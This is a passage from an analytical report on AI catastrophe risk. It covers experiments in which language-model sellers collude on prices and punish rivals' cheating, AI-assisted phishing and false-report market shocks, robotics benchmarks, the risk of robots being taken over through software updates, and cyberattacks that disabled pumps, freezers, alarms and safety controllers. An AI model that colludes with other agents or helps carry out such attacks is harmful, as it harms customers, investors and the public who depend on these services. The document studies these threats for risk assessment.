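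Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that traders can't be colluding without any agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and it may matter in court, but other investors lose money whatever the trading is called. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* explains that the losers are mainly investors who trade on price patterns when the market is quiet, and those who trade for unrelated reasons when it is noisy.

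### Whether language models do the same

Language models can keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 play sellers in a simulated market and told most of them to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
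| Two with unequal market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Cooperation mostly broke down when there were many sellers or the sellers differed, as is usual in real markets. But differences in model size didn't help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that sellers built on language models colluded significantly more when they could message each other.

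But high prices don't show that the agents punish cheating. Tran and Yu tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat in the copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Language models that traded shares did not punish cheating unless the researchers told them to. These models also earned no more than competitive profits, so they had no cartel to protect. Among the models that set prices for goods, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished cheating. It matched a rival's price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

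Training can change this. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against two kinds of opponent, one that copied its last price and one that kept undercutting it. Both versions learned to charge twice their cost, and each earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when it played against itself, so their prices and profits alone could not distinguish them. But the version trained against the copier ignored price cuts, while the one trained against the undercutter learned to match them, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

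Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever the cause. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Breaking up a cartel won't help if prices are high because each seller has misread the market. For the first claim, it matters that Tran and Yu's agents, like o3 in MindGames, could do well without modelling the other side. That doesn't show that current language models would collude in a real stock market, but these experiments don't rule it out either, since both research groups used simplified markets and mostly small or open models.

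### The false tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices had recovered about three minutes later.

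Writing the message took no special skill. The hackers' main advantage was access to an account that traders trusted, which they apparently gained after a phishing attack on the agency's staff. Language models can already match experts at phishing, so they have most of what this kind of attack requires.

It has much less bearing on the third claim than readers might expect from the headline figure. The $136 billion was a fall in the total value of all the shares, most of which were not sold. People who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers, and work in factories and offices continued as before. The loss was reversed within three minutes, so it isn't comparable to a $136 billion repair bill.

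Making a fortune from such a hoax is also difficult. A criminal who had bet $10 million on a fall would have made at most about $100,000 from a 1% drop, and only by closing the bet within minutes. A $1 billion profit would have required a bet of about $100 billion.

A false report that a bank is insolvent could do more lasting damage than a false report of a fire at the White House, because reporters can check on a fire within minutes but outsiders can't easily check a bank's solvency. If enough depositors withdraw their money, even a sound bank can fail. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank really had lost money, so the case shows how fast a run can move, but it doesn't show that a lie alone could start one.

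### Safeguards and the central banks' worries

Identity checks are a serious obstacle in ordinary markets, because brokers must know who their customers are. The organisers of the trading contests gave the models accounts, but an AI acting alone would need a willing person or a stolen identity. Blockchains generally have no such check, so anyone can open an account and attack a smart contract, although exchanges may ask for identification when the thief tries to turn the currency into dollars.

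A lack of capital similarly limits what an attacker can do. An account with $10,000 can't move the price of a large company's shares, and brokers restrict how much a customer can borrow. In SCONE-bench, the agents started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which few thieves have. But attacks on smart contracts are much less limited by capital, because cryptocurrency services offer flash loans. These need no collateral, since the loan is cancelled unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

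Surveillance should be good at catching someone who bets heavily just before a false report appears. It is less suited to detecting collusion between learning programs, which leaves no messages to find and may look the same in the price record as harmless behaviour, as it did in Tran and Yu's experiment. Their test requires copies of the market and the programs, so a regulator would need the trading firms to cooperate.

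Exchanges can also stop trading. US stock markets pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close at 20%. The fall in 2013 was too small to trigger a pause, and traders corrected it themselves. Pauses are more useful when people need time to check a story or switch off a faulty program. Cryptocurrency as a whole has no equivalent, although the developers of some contracts can freeze them.

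Central banks worry more about many similar AI trading systems than about a single clever one. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading systems built on similar models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said such systems could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee did not report that either had happened. The Bank's October 2025 warning about the high share prices of AI companies concerns a different danger, since investors can lose heavily on those shares without any AI system doing harm.

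*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that a market able to withstand random traders may not withstand traders who run the same model and so share its errors. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average error is only about 30 cents, because most of the errors cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average error is about $5.50, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. Their combined selling could make a crisis worse even if none of them were good at trading or intended any harm.

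## Language models that control robots, and Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is often cited by people who expect AI to be competent at breaking into networks long before it is competent at plumbing, and LeCun often invokes it when he talks about dishwashers. It bears on the second claim, that the ability to do digital and social harm arrives before physical competence. How long physical competence lags behind depends on what causes the gap.

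### Evolution or training data

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is a trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find walking easy and algebra hard because their brains have had far longer to adapt to walking, and machines don't have that handicap with algebra.

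Evolution can't have stored the experience itself in our genes, however. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, some 250,000 times less. Genes can specify how a brain is built and how it learns, but a child has to learn most of the rest. Evolution should therefore have given people especially good ways of learning skills that are ancient and valuable for survival. Erdil suggests that we can recognise these skills by how little people differ in them. For example, nearly everybody walks well, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another.

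The rival explanation is that training data is plentiful for text and code but scarce for physical skills. According to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the robot company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of recordings specific to the task for most of its hardest demonstrations, which included turning a key in a lock. Feedback also matters, because a model in training can attempt thousands of programming problems and find out immediately which answers work, while a real robot has to carry out each attempt physically, which is slow.

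Erdil thinks both explanations are partly right, and for many abilities they predict the same thing. The interesting cases are those where they differ.

| Ability | If evolution sets the order | If data and feedback set it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | early | early |
| Persuading people by text | late, if manipulation is an ancient skill | early |
| Trading shares | early | late, because luck hides which decisions were good |
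| Using a computer through its screen | late, because it needs vision | late, because few people record their clicks |
| Driving and flying | late | fairly early, where vehicles record their journeys |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | late | late, until somebody collects the data |

The availability of data and feedback explains the evidence on persuasion and trading better than evolution does. AI had out-persuaded professional canvassers by May 2026, only a month after a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on an office. Language models traded badly, even though evolution didn't prepare people to trade shares. Persuasion is an imperfect test, though, because Erdil could answer that talking is recent even if manipulation is old. He argues that communication faced little selection until human culture took off.

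### Digital work that lagged

For a long time, AI was far worse at clicking buttons on a screen than at writing code, even though clicking requires no more physical-world competence. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress across nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated how long each benchmark's tasks take people, then used published scores to calculate time horizons at 50% success.

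| Kind of work | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

Poor vision can't fully explain the lag in computer use. In OSWorld, a test in which agents work from images of the screen, the designers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which resembles a milder version of Moravec's paradox. But agents lagged by about as much in WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. A shortage of recordings and clear feedback would explain both lags, although METR did not test this. A model's competence may depend more on whether it can practise a task, and less on whether the task is physical, than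 the skeptic's argument suggests.

It also makes the second claim more precise. This weakness affects a fraudster whose agent has to click through a bank's website, but not an attacker who types commands.

How many years a gap represents depends on how fast the slower ability is improving. If one horizon is R times shorter than another, the time it needs to reach the other's present level is

log₂(R) × doubling time

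With R = 50 and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, the lag would be more than nine years, though this is only an illustration because METR had no comparable horizon for driving. A nine-year lag would give a society much more time to use what it learns from digital attacks than a two-year lag, which would give it very little.

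These figures are old for this field. They are also noisy, because METR often had only overall scores to work from and OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind. If the horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. But the horizon for hacking, which AISI measured separately, was growing about as fast, so the gap between the two may not have narrowed.

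### Passing the butter

Robot companies increasingly use a language model to decide what a robot should do and a separate trained controller to move its joints. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs, 2025) tested only the decisions, so it used a small wheeled robot that needed no arms. Language models had to use the robot to deliver butter in a building, and could tell it to drive, turn, take a photograph, look at a map or send a message.

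Six models attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 100% |
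| Wait for the customer to confirm the pick-up | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall, succeeding in 12 of 30 runs (40%), while people averaged 95%. The samples are small, but the gap is real, because the model's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 25% to 58%.

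These results seem at first to support LeCun. The models repeatedly chose destinations in a straight line through walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% result for route planning to luck, because robots that kept failing sometimes drifted around the right corner. One model drove its robot off the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them as a warning.

The two worst results, though, were failures of social understanding. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later. Predicting that a person needs longer than that to fetch butter takes a little knowledge of people but almost no physics. Even so, leaving out the two social tasks would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 55%, so spatial reasoning was also a serious problem.

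Gemini ER 1.5, which Google fine-tuned for robots, scored only 27%. This is weak evidence that training on robotics doesn't help, because the model responds about as fast as Google's smaller Flash models and may be built on one. All of these models date from 2025.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a different sort of test, which the company ran in August 2025. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams and tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

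Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong advice online, discarded the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude mistakenly told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog in time.

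The experiment involved two small teams on a single day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, approved the commands and told the model when to go on to the next task.

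| | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1, working alone, had got stuck on the connection. Anthropic says it made no special effort to train its models for robotics during those ten months.

Most of what Opus 4.7 did so quickly was software work. It still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the target, but clumsily. People using a hand-held controller had managed to fetch the ball after some practice, by watching where it went and correcting the next nudge. Neither team had managed to program the dog to fetch the ball by itself, although a more experienced researcher later did. An attacker who wants a robot to go somewhere and film something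 now needs much less expertise than in 2025, but one who needs it to push or grip things accurately has gained less.

### What happens without a trained controller

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on several robots, most of them simulated, and varied how much the model had to do itself. When models directed each movement of a robotic arm, they completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the ground.

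One reason is that language models are too slow. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but a language model takes two and a half to five seconds to make one, even without its reasoning step. It would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model produced each decision, so the failures with legged robots had other causes as well.

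Much of the trouble was that the models lost track of where things were. Adding a cursor that reported which object it was pointing at and how far away it was raised Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration. No model completed a lap of an office corridor with a real robot dog, and Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a glass door because it had seen the target's reflection in it. These results are evidence that current language models have a poor model of physical space, and they are better evidence of this than any chess game.

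A system built around a language model may be physically competent even if the model alone is not. Models did far better when they gave general directions to a controller that could already walk or grip. But in most cases the controller did better without the model. With the arm, adding any of the models worsened the controller's performance on familiar tasks, though Mythos Preview sometimes helped it complete tasks that it couldn't do alone. The controller handles balance and contact forces for the model, much as a person might be persuaded to pull a lever for an AI. Anyone who wanted results in the physical world would buy a robot with such a controller already installed, so tests of language models on their own understate what those models could help to do.

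### Robots already at work

Rivière and Denain surveyed what autonomous robots could do in February 2026, whatever kind of AI they used.

| Task | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Inspecting cables and pipes under water | commercial use |
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | commercial use |
| Delivering food | limited commercial use |
| Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | works in the laboratory |
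| Inserting keys and other small objects, cleaning a kitchen | serious limits in the laboratory |
| Cooking simple meals, assembling furniture | only fragments shown |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and one of Amazon's works at close to human speed. This counts against a simple version of the second claim, because machines were competent at some physical jobs, by the standard of a paid worker, before any language model could take over a company's network.

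Those robots, however, work in places that people designed around them, whereas AI agents have broken into networks that nobody had prepared for them. The comparable physical ability would be handling unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar building, which robots have rarely demonstrated. Most demonstrations involve robots trained for a particular task in a particular setting. The main exceptions are Physical Intelligence's laundry and tidying robots, which have worked in homes that were not in their training data.

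Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person to do a task, but they can partly make up for this by working longer hours. A robot that takes five times as long and runs for 20 hours a day still does four hours of human work.

Robots have improved faster at moving around than at handling objects. Evolution alone doesn't explain this well, since animals moved around long before they had hands. Rivière and Denain argue that small errors matter less in navigation, because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Training in simulation also transfers better to moving around than to handling objects.

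The first physical abilities AI gains are likely to be those that require only getting to a place or following something. In August 2026, OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* described an evaluation in which a cheap drone followed someone around a house by facial recognition, using software written with publicly available AI models. Anthropic and Andon Labs have built Drone-Bench, a benchmark for finding and following a target from the air. The gap between digital and physical ability may therefore already be small for surveillance and intimidation, though it still looks large for work that needs hands.

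### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for machines. He says researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, ignoring the many that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and seldom considering those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices.

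A small example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, so that difficulty for people tells us nothing about difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and machines differ but only a tenth of the others, 220 tasks remain:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 | 100 |
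| Hard for people | 100 | 10 |

The correlation in this sample is −0.82, though in the full set it is zero.

Narayanan is right that the paradox can't be trusted as a general law, but the second claim doesn't depend on a general law. It concerns a short list of dangerous abilities that we can check individually. His account of what makes tasks hard for machines also fits that list fairly well. He suspects that AI improves quickly where it can get immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess, and slowly where it can't, as in legal argument. Hackers usually get such feedback too. If he is right, hacking came early because success is easy to verify, and robots could catch up once somebody finds a cheap way to give them as much practice.

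He therefore warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Computer vision was once a standard example of a task that was hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning produced a sudden breakthrough, although the main ideas had existed since the 1980s. There are early signs of a similar change in robotics, from the kind of broad training that also changed language processing. The Toyota Research Institute compared a robot model trained on broad data with specialists trained on single tasks, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. The broad model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks.

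Narayanan is less worried about breakthroughs than this might suggest, because he thinks new technology takes many years to spread. Waymo, for example, was testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. His argument is reasonable for businesses, but criminals were using the ARTEX hacking framework within about a month of its release. The argument should hold better for robots, because somebody has to build and sell them first.

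### Robots that improve after they are sold

Even that delay could disappear if the robots are already in people's homes. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that millions of robots, including drones and self-driving cars, may one day be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. Suppose ten million capable machines are in use and factories make a million a year. Replacing them all would take ten years, but an update could reach most of them within days.

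The warning depends on several conditions. The worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe require artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might arrive. The robots would also have to be mobile and dexterous and carry enough computing power. A software update can't add an arm to a robot vacuum cleaner or improve a robot's batteries, which last about two hours in the best four-legged robots.

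Within those limits the mechanism is plausible. Project Fetch showed how much more a newer model could do with the same kind of hardware, and an update that also improved a robot's controller would remove the obstacle that Berman and colleagues found most serious. An attacker wouldn't have to make that improvement, because if manufacturers build robots that can work in any house, anyone who breaks into those robots gains their physical competence without having to understand it. AI's physical abilities could therefore catch up with its digital ones quite suddenly, through the work of companies that intend no harm.

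Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from taking over a robot by sending it a false update over the air, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had altered the manufacturer's own update, as in a supply-chain attack. The limits they propose on a robot's speed, range of motion and strength would still protect people in that case, but only if manufacturers build them into the motors rather than the software.

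## Digital attacks that stopped or damaged physical equipment

Computers already run pumps, circuit breakers and freezers, so an attacker who takes over those computers can control the machines without capable robots. The third claim, that digital harm can reach the scale of catastrophe without physical competence, depends heavily on how much the attacker must know about the machinery. The skeptic's fallback position looks strong if causing serious damage requires an engineer's knowledge of the plant, but much weaker if guessing a weak password and switching equipment off is enough.

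| Attack | Knowledge of machinery the attackers needed | Physical result | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | none | the owner shut the pipeline | 5 days |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | which control opens a circuit breaker | about 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
| US water utilities, 2026 | very little | pumps stopped, some flooding | mostly hours for water, longer for automatic control |
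| European supermarkets, 2026 | which setting warms a freezer | spoiled food | a few days at most for one large chain |
| Stuxnet, around 2009 | how centrifuges break | about 1,000 wrecked centrifuges | Iran had to replace them |

### An office attack that closed a pipeline

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group used a leaked password for an old remote-access account, then locked the company's files and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no evidence that it had reached the computers that run the pumps. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid the ransom, about $4.4 million.

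DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. If so, it caused a pipeline to shut down without knowing anything about pipelines or foreseeing the shutdown. An AI agent with no model of the physical world could have the same effect. Colonial's managers shut the pipeline down themselves, and they could restart it because nothing in it was broken.

### Using the operators' own controls

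On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power in western Ukraine through the control systems of three electricity companies. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, stealing passwords and learning how the staff worked. They then logged in as the operators and opened circuit breakers from the operators' own screens, while staff at one company watched the cursor move by itself.

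The attackers needed little knowledge of electricity because the control software showed each breaker as a symbol and turned a click into the right command. They also disabled communication equipment so that the companies couldn't close the breakers remotely, but engineers drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power returned within hours, though the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

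A second attack, in December 2016, cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued that the attackers also meant to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they restored power. That part of the attack failed because of programming mistakes.

### What it took to break centrifuges

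Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Natanz in Iran that enriched uranium by spinning it at very high speed. At intervals it made them spin too fast or too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Reporters and researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

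The designers had to know which speeds would damage this type of centrifuge, how the plant had arranged its machines and what the operators would notice. According to the *New York Times*, they tested the software on real centrifuges of the same type, some from Libya. A language model might work out some of this information from manuals and stolen engineering files, but the designers evidently didn't trust calculation alone.

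This knowledge was also hard to reuse. Stuxnet spread to around 100,000 computers, but its destructive code ran only where it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz. An attacker who has learned to break one plant may have to start again at the next, whereas a method for locking operators out of a controller can be reused wherever that controller is in use.

### Water utilities in the summer of 2026

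On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, as ABC News reported in *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Other states soon reported similar incidents, and the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency counted at least seven affected states in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that monitor equipment or switch it on and off. The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers they could reach from the internet, so operators could no longer see or control the connected equipment.

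That requires some knowledge of controllers but almost none of water treatment. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. Staff took roughly 90 minutes to bring the plant back under manual control, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand. The count of 30 overstates the damage because the state included every system with signs of malicious activity, whether or not it had lost service, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Officials found no evidence that the attack had contaminated the water or interrupted its delivery to residents. Michigan's nine affected systems also kept operating safely, an official told the Associated Press in KXXV's *FBI investigates as Michigan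 joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

WSB-TV's *Attacks on water supply* reports that pumping stations went down in Clayton County, Georgia. Water pressure fell in the north of the county, and the utility advised people to boil their water. It restored service within hours and lifted the advice after tests showed the water was safe, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clayton County Water Authority*.

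Elsewhere, the FBI and EPA reported flooding and lost pressure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", so not every utility recovered as quickly as Braham.

The severity depended partly on what each controller did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. The attackers didn't need to know either of these things, or that switching off a pump can endanger health because low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

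One organisation told the FBI that it had found altered control programs at several sites. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes related activity in which attackers disabled shutdown and alarm functions and falsified what operators saw. Stuxnet also deceived operators, but disabling an alarm takes much less knowledge than working out how to damage a machine.

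By the end of July, US officials suspected Iranian hackers of the Minnesota attack but had not reached a firm conclusion, and they were also considering whether someone had tried to disguise its source (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*). In April, the EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were disrupting controls at water systems. Mondaq reports that two groups linked to Iran later claimed responsibility for the attack in Minnesota.

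### Freezers that heated themselves

In October 2026, attackers spoiled food in hundreds of French supermarkets by tampering with refrigeration controls overnight. About three weeks later, similar attacks hit shops in at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). In Belgium the attackers switched units to defrost mode, and in Sweden they set some freezers to 50°C. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) traces the October attack to flaws in management systems reachable from the internet. Many of the affected units were so old that no fix was available.

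A freezer has to melt the ice on its cooling coils now and then, so its designers give it a way to warm them. The attackers only had to turn this function on at the wrong time. They damaged goods without having to know how to break a freezer, which puts these attacks somewhere between stopping equipment and destroying it. (A setting of 50°C doesn't prove that the food reached 50°C, as Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026) points out.)

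The Swedish chain ICA told TechCentral.ie that the attack had affected 23 stores, eight of which threw food away (*European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*). In Ireland, SuperValu removed chilled and frozen products from 13 stores as a precaution. A Belgian butcher's shop lost about €15,000 worth of meat, according to Cybernews (*Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*). The Delhaize chain had problems at dozens of stores but was fully operating again within days.

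Technicians from Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, spent the night disconnecting units from the network. This kind of repair can create a queue. If N shops each need h hours of work and k crews are available, the last shop is safe after about

N × h / k hours

If ten crews each spent two hours per shop (both figures are invented), they would need eight hours to get through 40 shops, and doubling the number of shops would double the wait. A water utility with its own staff doesn't have to wait its turn, but utilities that share a contractor might. The FBI and EPA warned that contractors had set up similar networks for several of the water utilities, which could also help someone repeat a successful attack at another utility.

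The losses are still very small compared with a catastrophe. ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* reports that the security company Forescout found 12,976 refrigeration systems exposed to the internet in 99 countries. If an attacker spoiled €15,000 worth of food at every one of them, the loss would be

12,976 × €15,000 ≈ €195 million

A large supermarket could lose more than a butcher, and one exposed system may control several units. But the average loss would have to be about 500 times larger for the total to reach even €100 billion.

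Nobody had claimed the attacks by early November, and investigators had not identified the culprits. Khaleej Times' *Hackers target supermarket freezers as Europe moves to prevent further attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was treating earlier freezer failures at US military shops as suspected cyberattacks, but had not publicly linked them to the European attacks.

### Whether AI played a part

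No investigator has publicly documented a role for AI in the July water attacks or the refrigeration attacks. The FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their July notice.

In August five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers in a separate campaign were using AI-generated programs to study and test attacks on Siemens controllers in American plants. Some of the targeted controllers run safety systems. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

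Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* calls a link to the water attacks likely, but the agencies did not make that connection. Rockwell, not Siemens, made the controllers that the FBI had seen attacked at the water utilities. The same attacker could still be responsible for both, but the difference is a good reason not to describe the water attacks as AI attacks.

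The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools, though they published no measurements. That expertise is mostly knowledge of controllers, which AISI's Cooling Tower range also tests. But the agencies added that attackers who can read a controller's data can use it to learn how a plant operates. Attackers may therefore be able to get some of the physical knowledge they lack from the network.

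An AI agent could probably have carried out the simpler water attacks, which were much less demanding than designing another Stuxnet. This is an inference from similar tasks, since agents have broken into online shops and a controller with no password should be easier to break into.

### Safety devices and the step to mass casualties

A freezer that accepts a command to heat itself has very little protection against a hostile operator. Chemical plants and power stations usually have more, including separate safety controllers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous and devices that don't depend on software, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens under high pressure.

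Suppose that a dangerous fault leads to an explosion only if the operators miss the alarm, the automatic shutdown fails and the relief valve sticks. If these failures are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, then

P(explosion) = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. An attacker who silences the alarm and disables the shutdown raises the probability to 1 in 100. (These are invented numbers too.) This is a thousandfold increase, but the valve still stops 99 attacks in 100. To do better, the attacker has to find a kind of damage that the valve doesn't prevent, which means understanding the process.

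The closest known attempt came in 2017, when attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with software now called Triton. Their tampering triggered an automatic shutdown of the plant, which eventually exposed them. The US government later sanctioned a Russian state research institute for helping to build the tools, so this attack also seems to have depended on specialists.

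The commands that damage equipment can be simple. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. They understood how generators fail and had designed the test to get around the usual protection. An attacker could reuse such knowledge on similar equipment, and an AI might find it in technical literature. The difficulty of destroying equipment will therefore be weaker evidence for the skeptic's fallback position if AI models become good at engineering.

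Even an attack that destroys equipment doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges with no known deaths. To kill thousands of people directly, an attacker would normally have to defeat the barriers containing something dangerous and release it near a large population, which none of these attacks came close to doing.

Safety devices do much less to protect people from the loss of a service. A relief valve can prevent an explosion, but it can't pump water or heat homes. An attacker with no understanding of physics could cause many deaths just by switching off equipment, if enough people lost power or water for long enough. In Ukraine and Minnesota, staff prevented a prolonged loss of service by going to the equipment and operating it by hand.

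## The largest digital disruptions so far and how they were repaired

Most computer failures do little lasting harm because somebody restores the service. The third claim, about catastrophe, therefore depends on recoverability, meaning how fully and quickly a society can restore what an attack disrupted.

In 2017, the NotPetya malware scrambled the disks of the computers it reached. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped many more computers but left their data intact. AI played no known part in either disruption.

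| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | 49,000 at the shipping company Maersk; no reliable total | about 8.5 million |
| Estimated loss | about $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion at the largest US companies |
| Recovery | 10 days for most of Maersk's network | 97% of machines within 6 days |

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through a hijacked update to their accounting software, then copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. It demanded a ransom, but paying didn't bring the data back. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies that did business with Ukraine. A White House assessment estimated the damage at $10 billion, and *Illuminating cyber crime*, from the London insurance market Lloyd's, gives the same figure.

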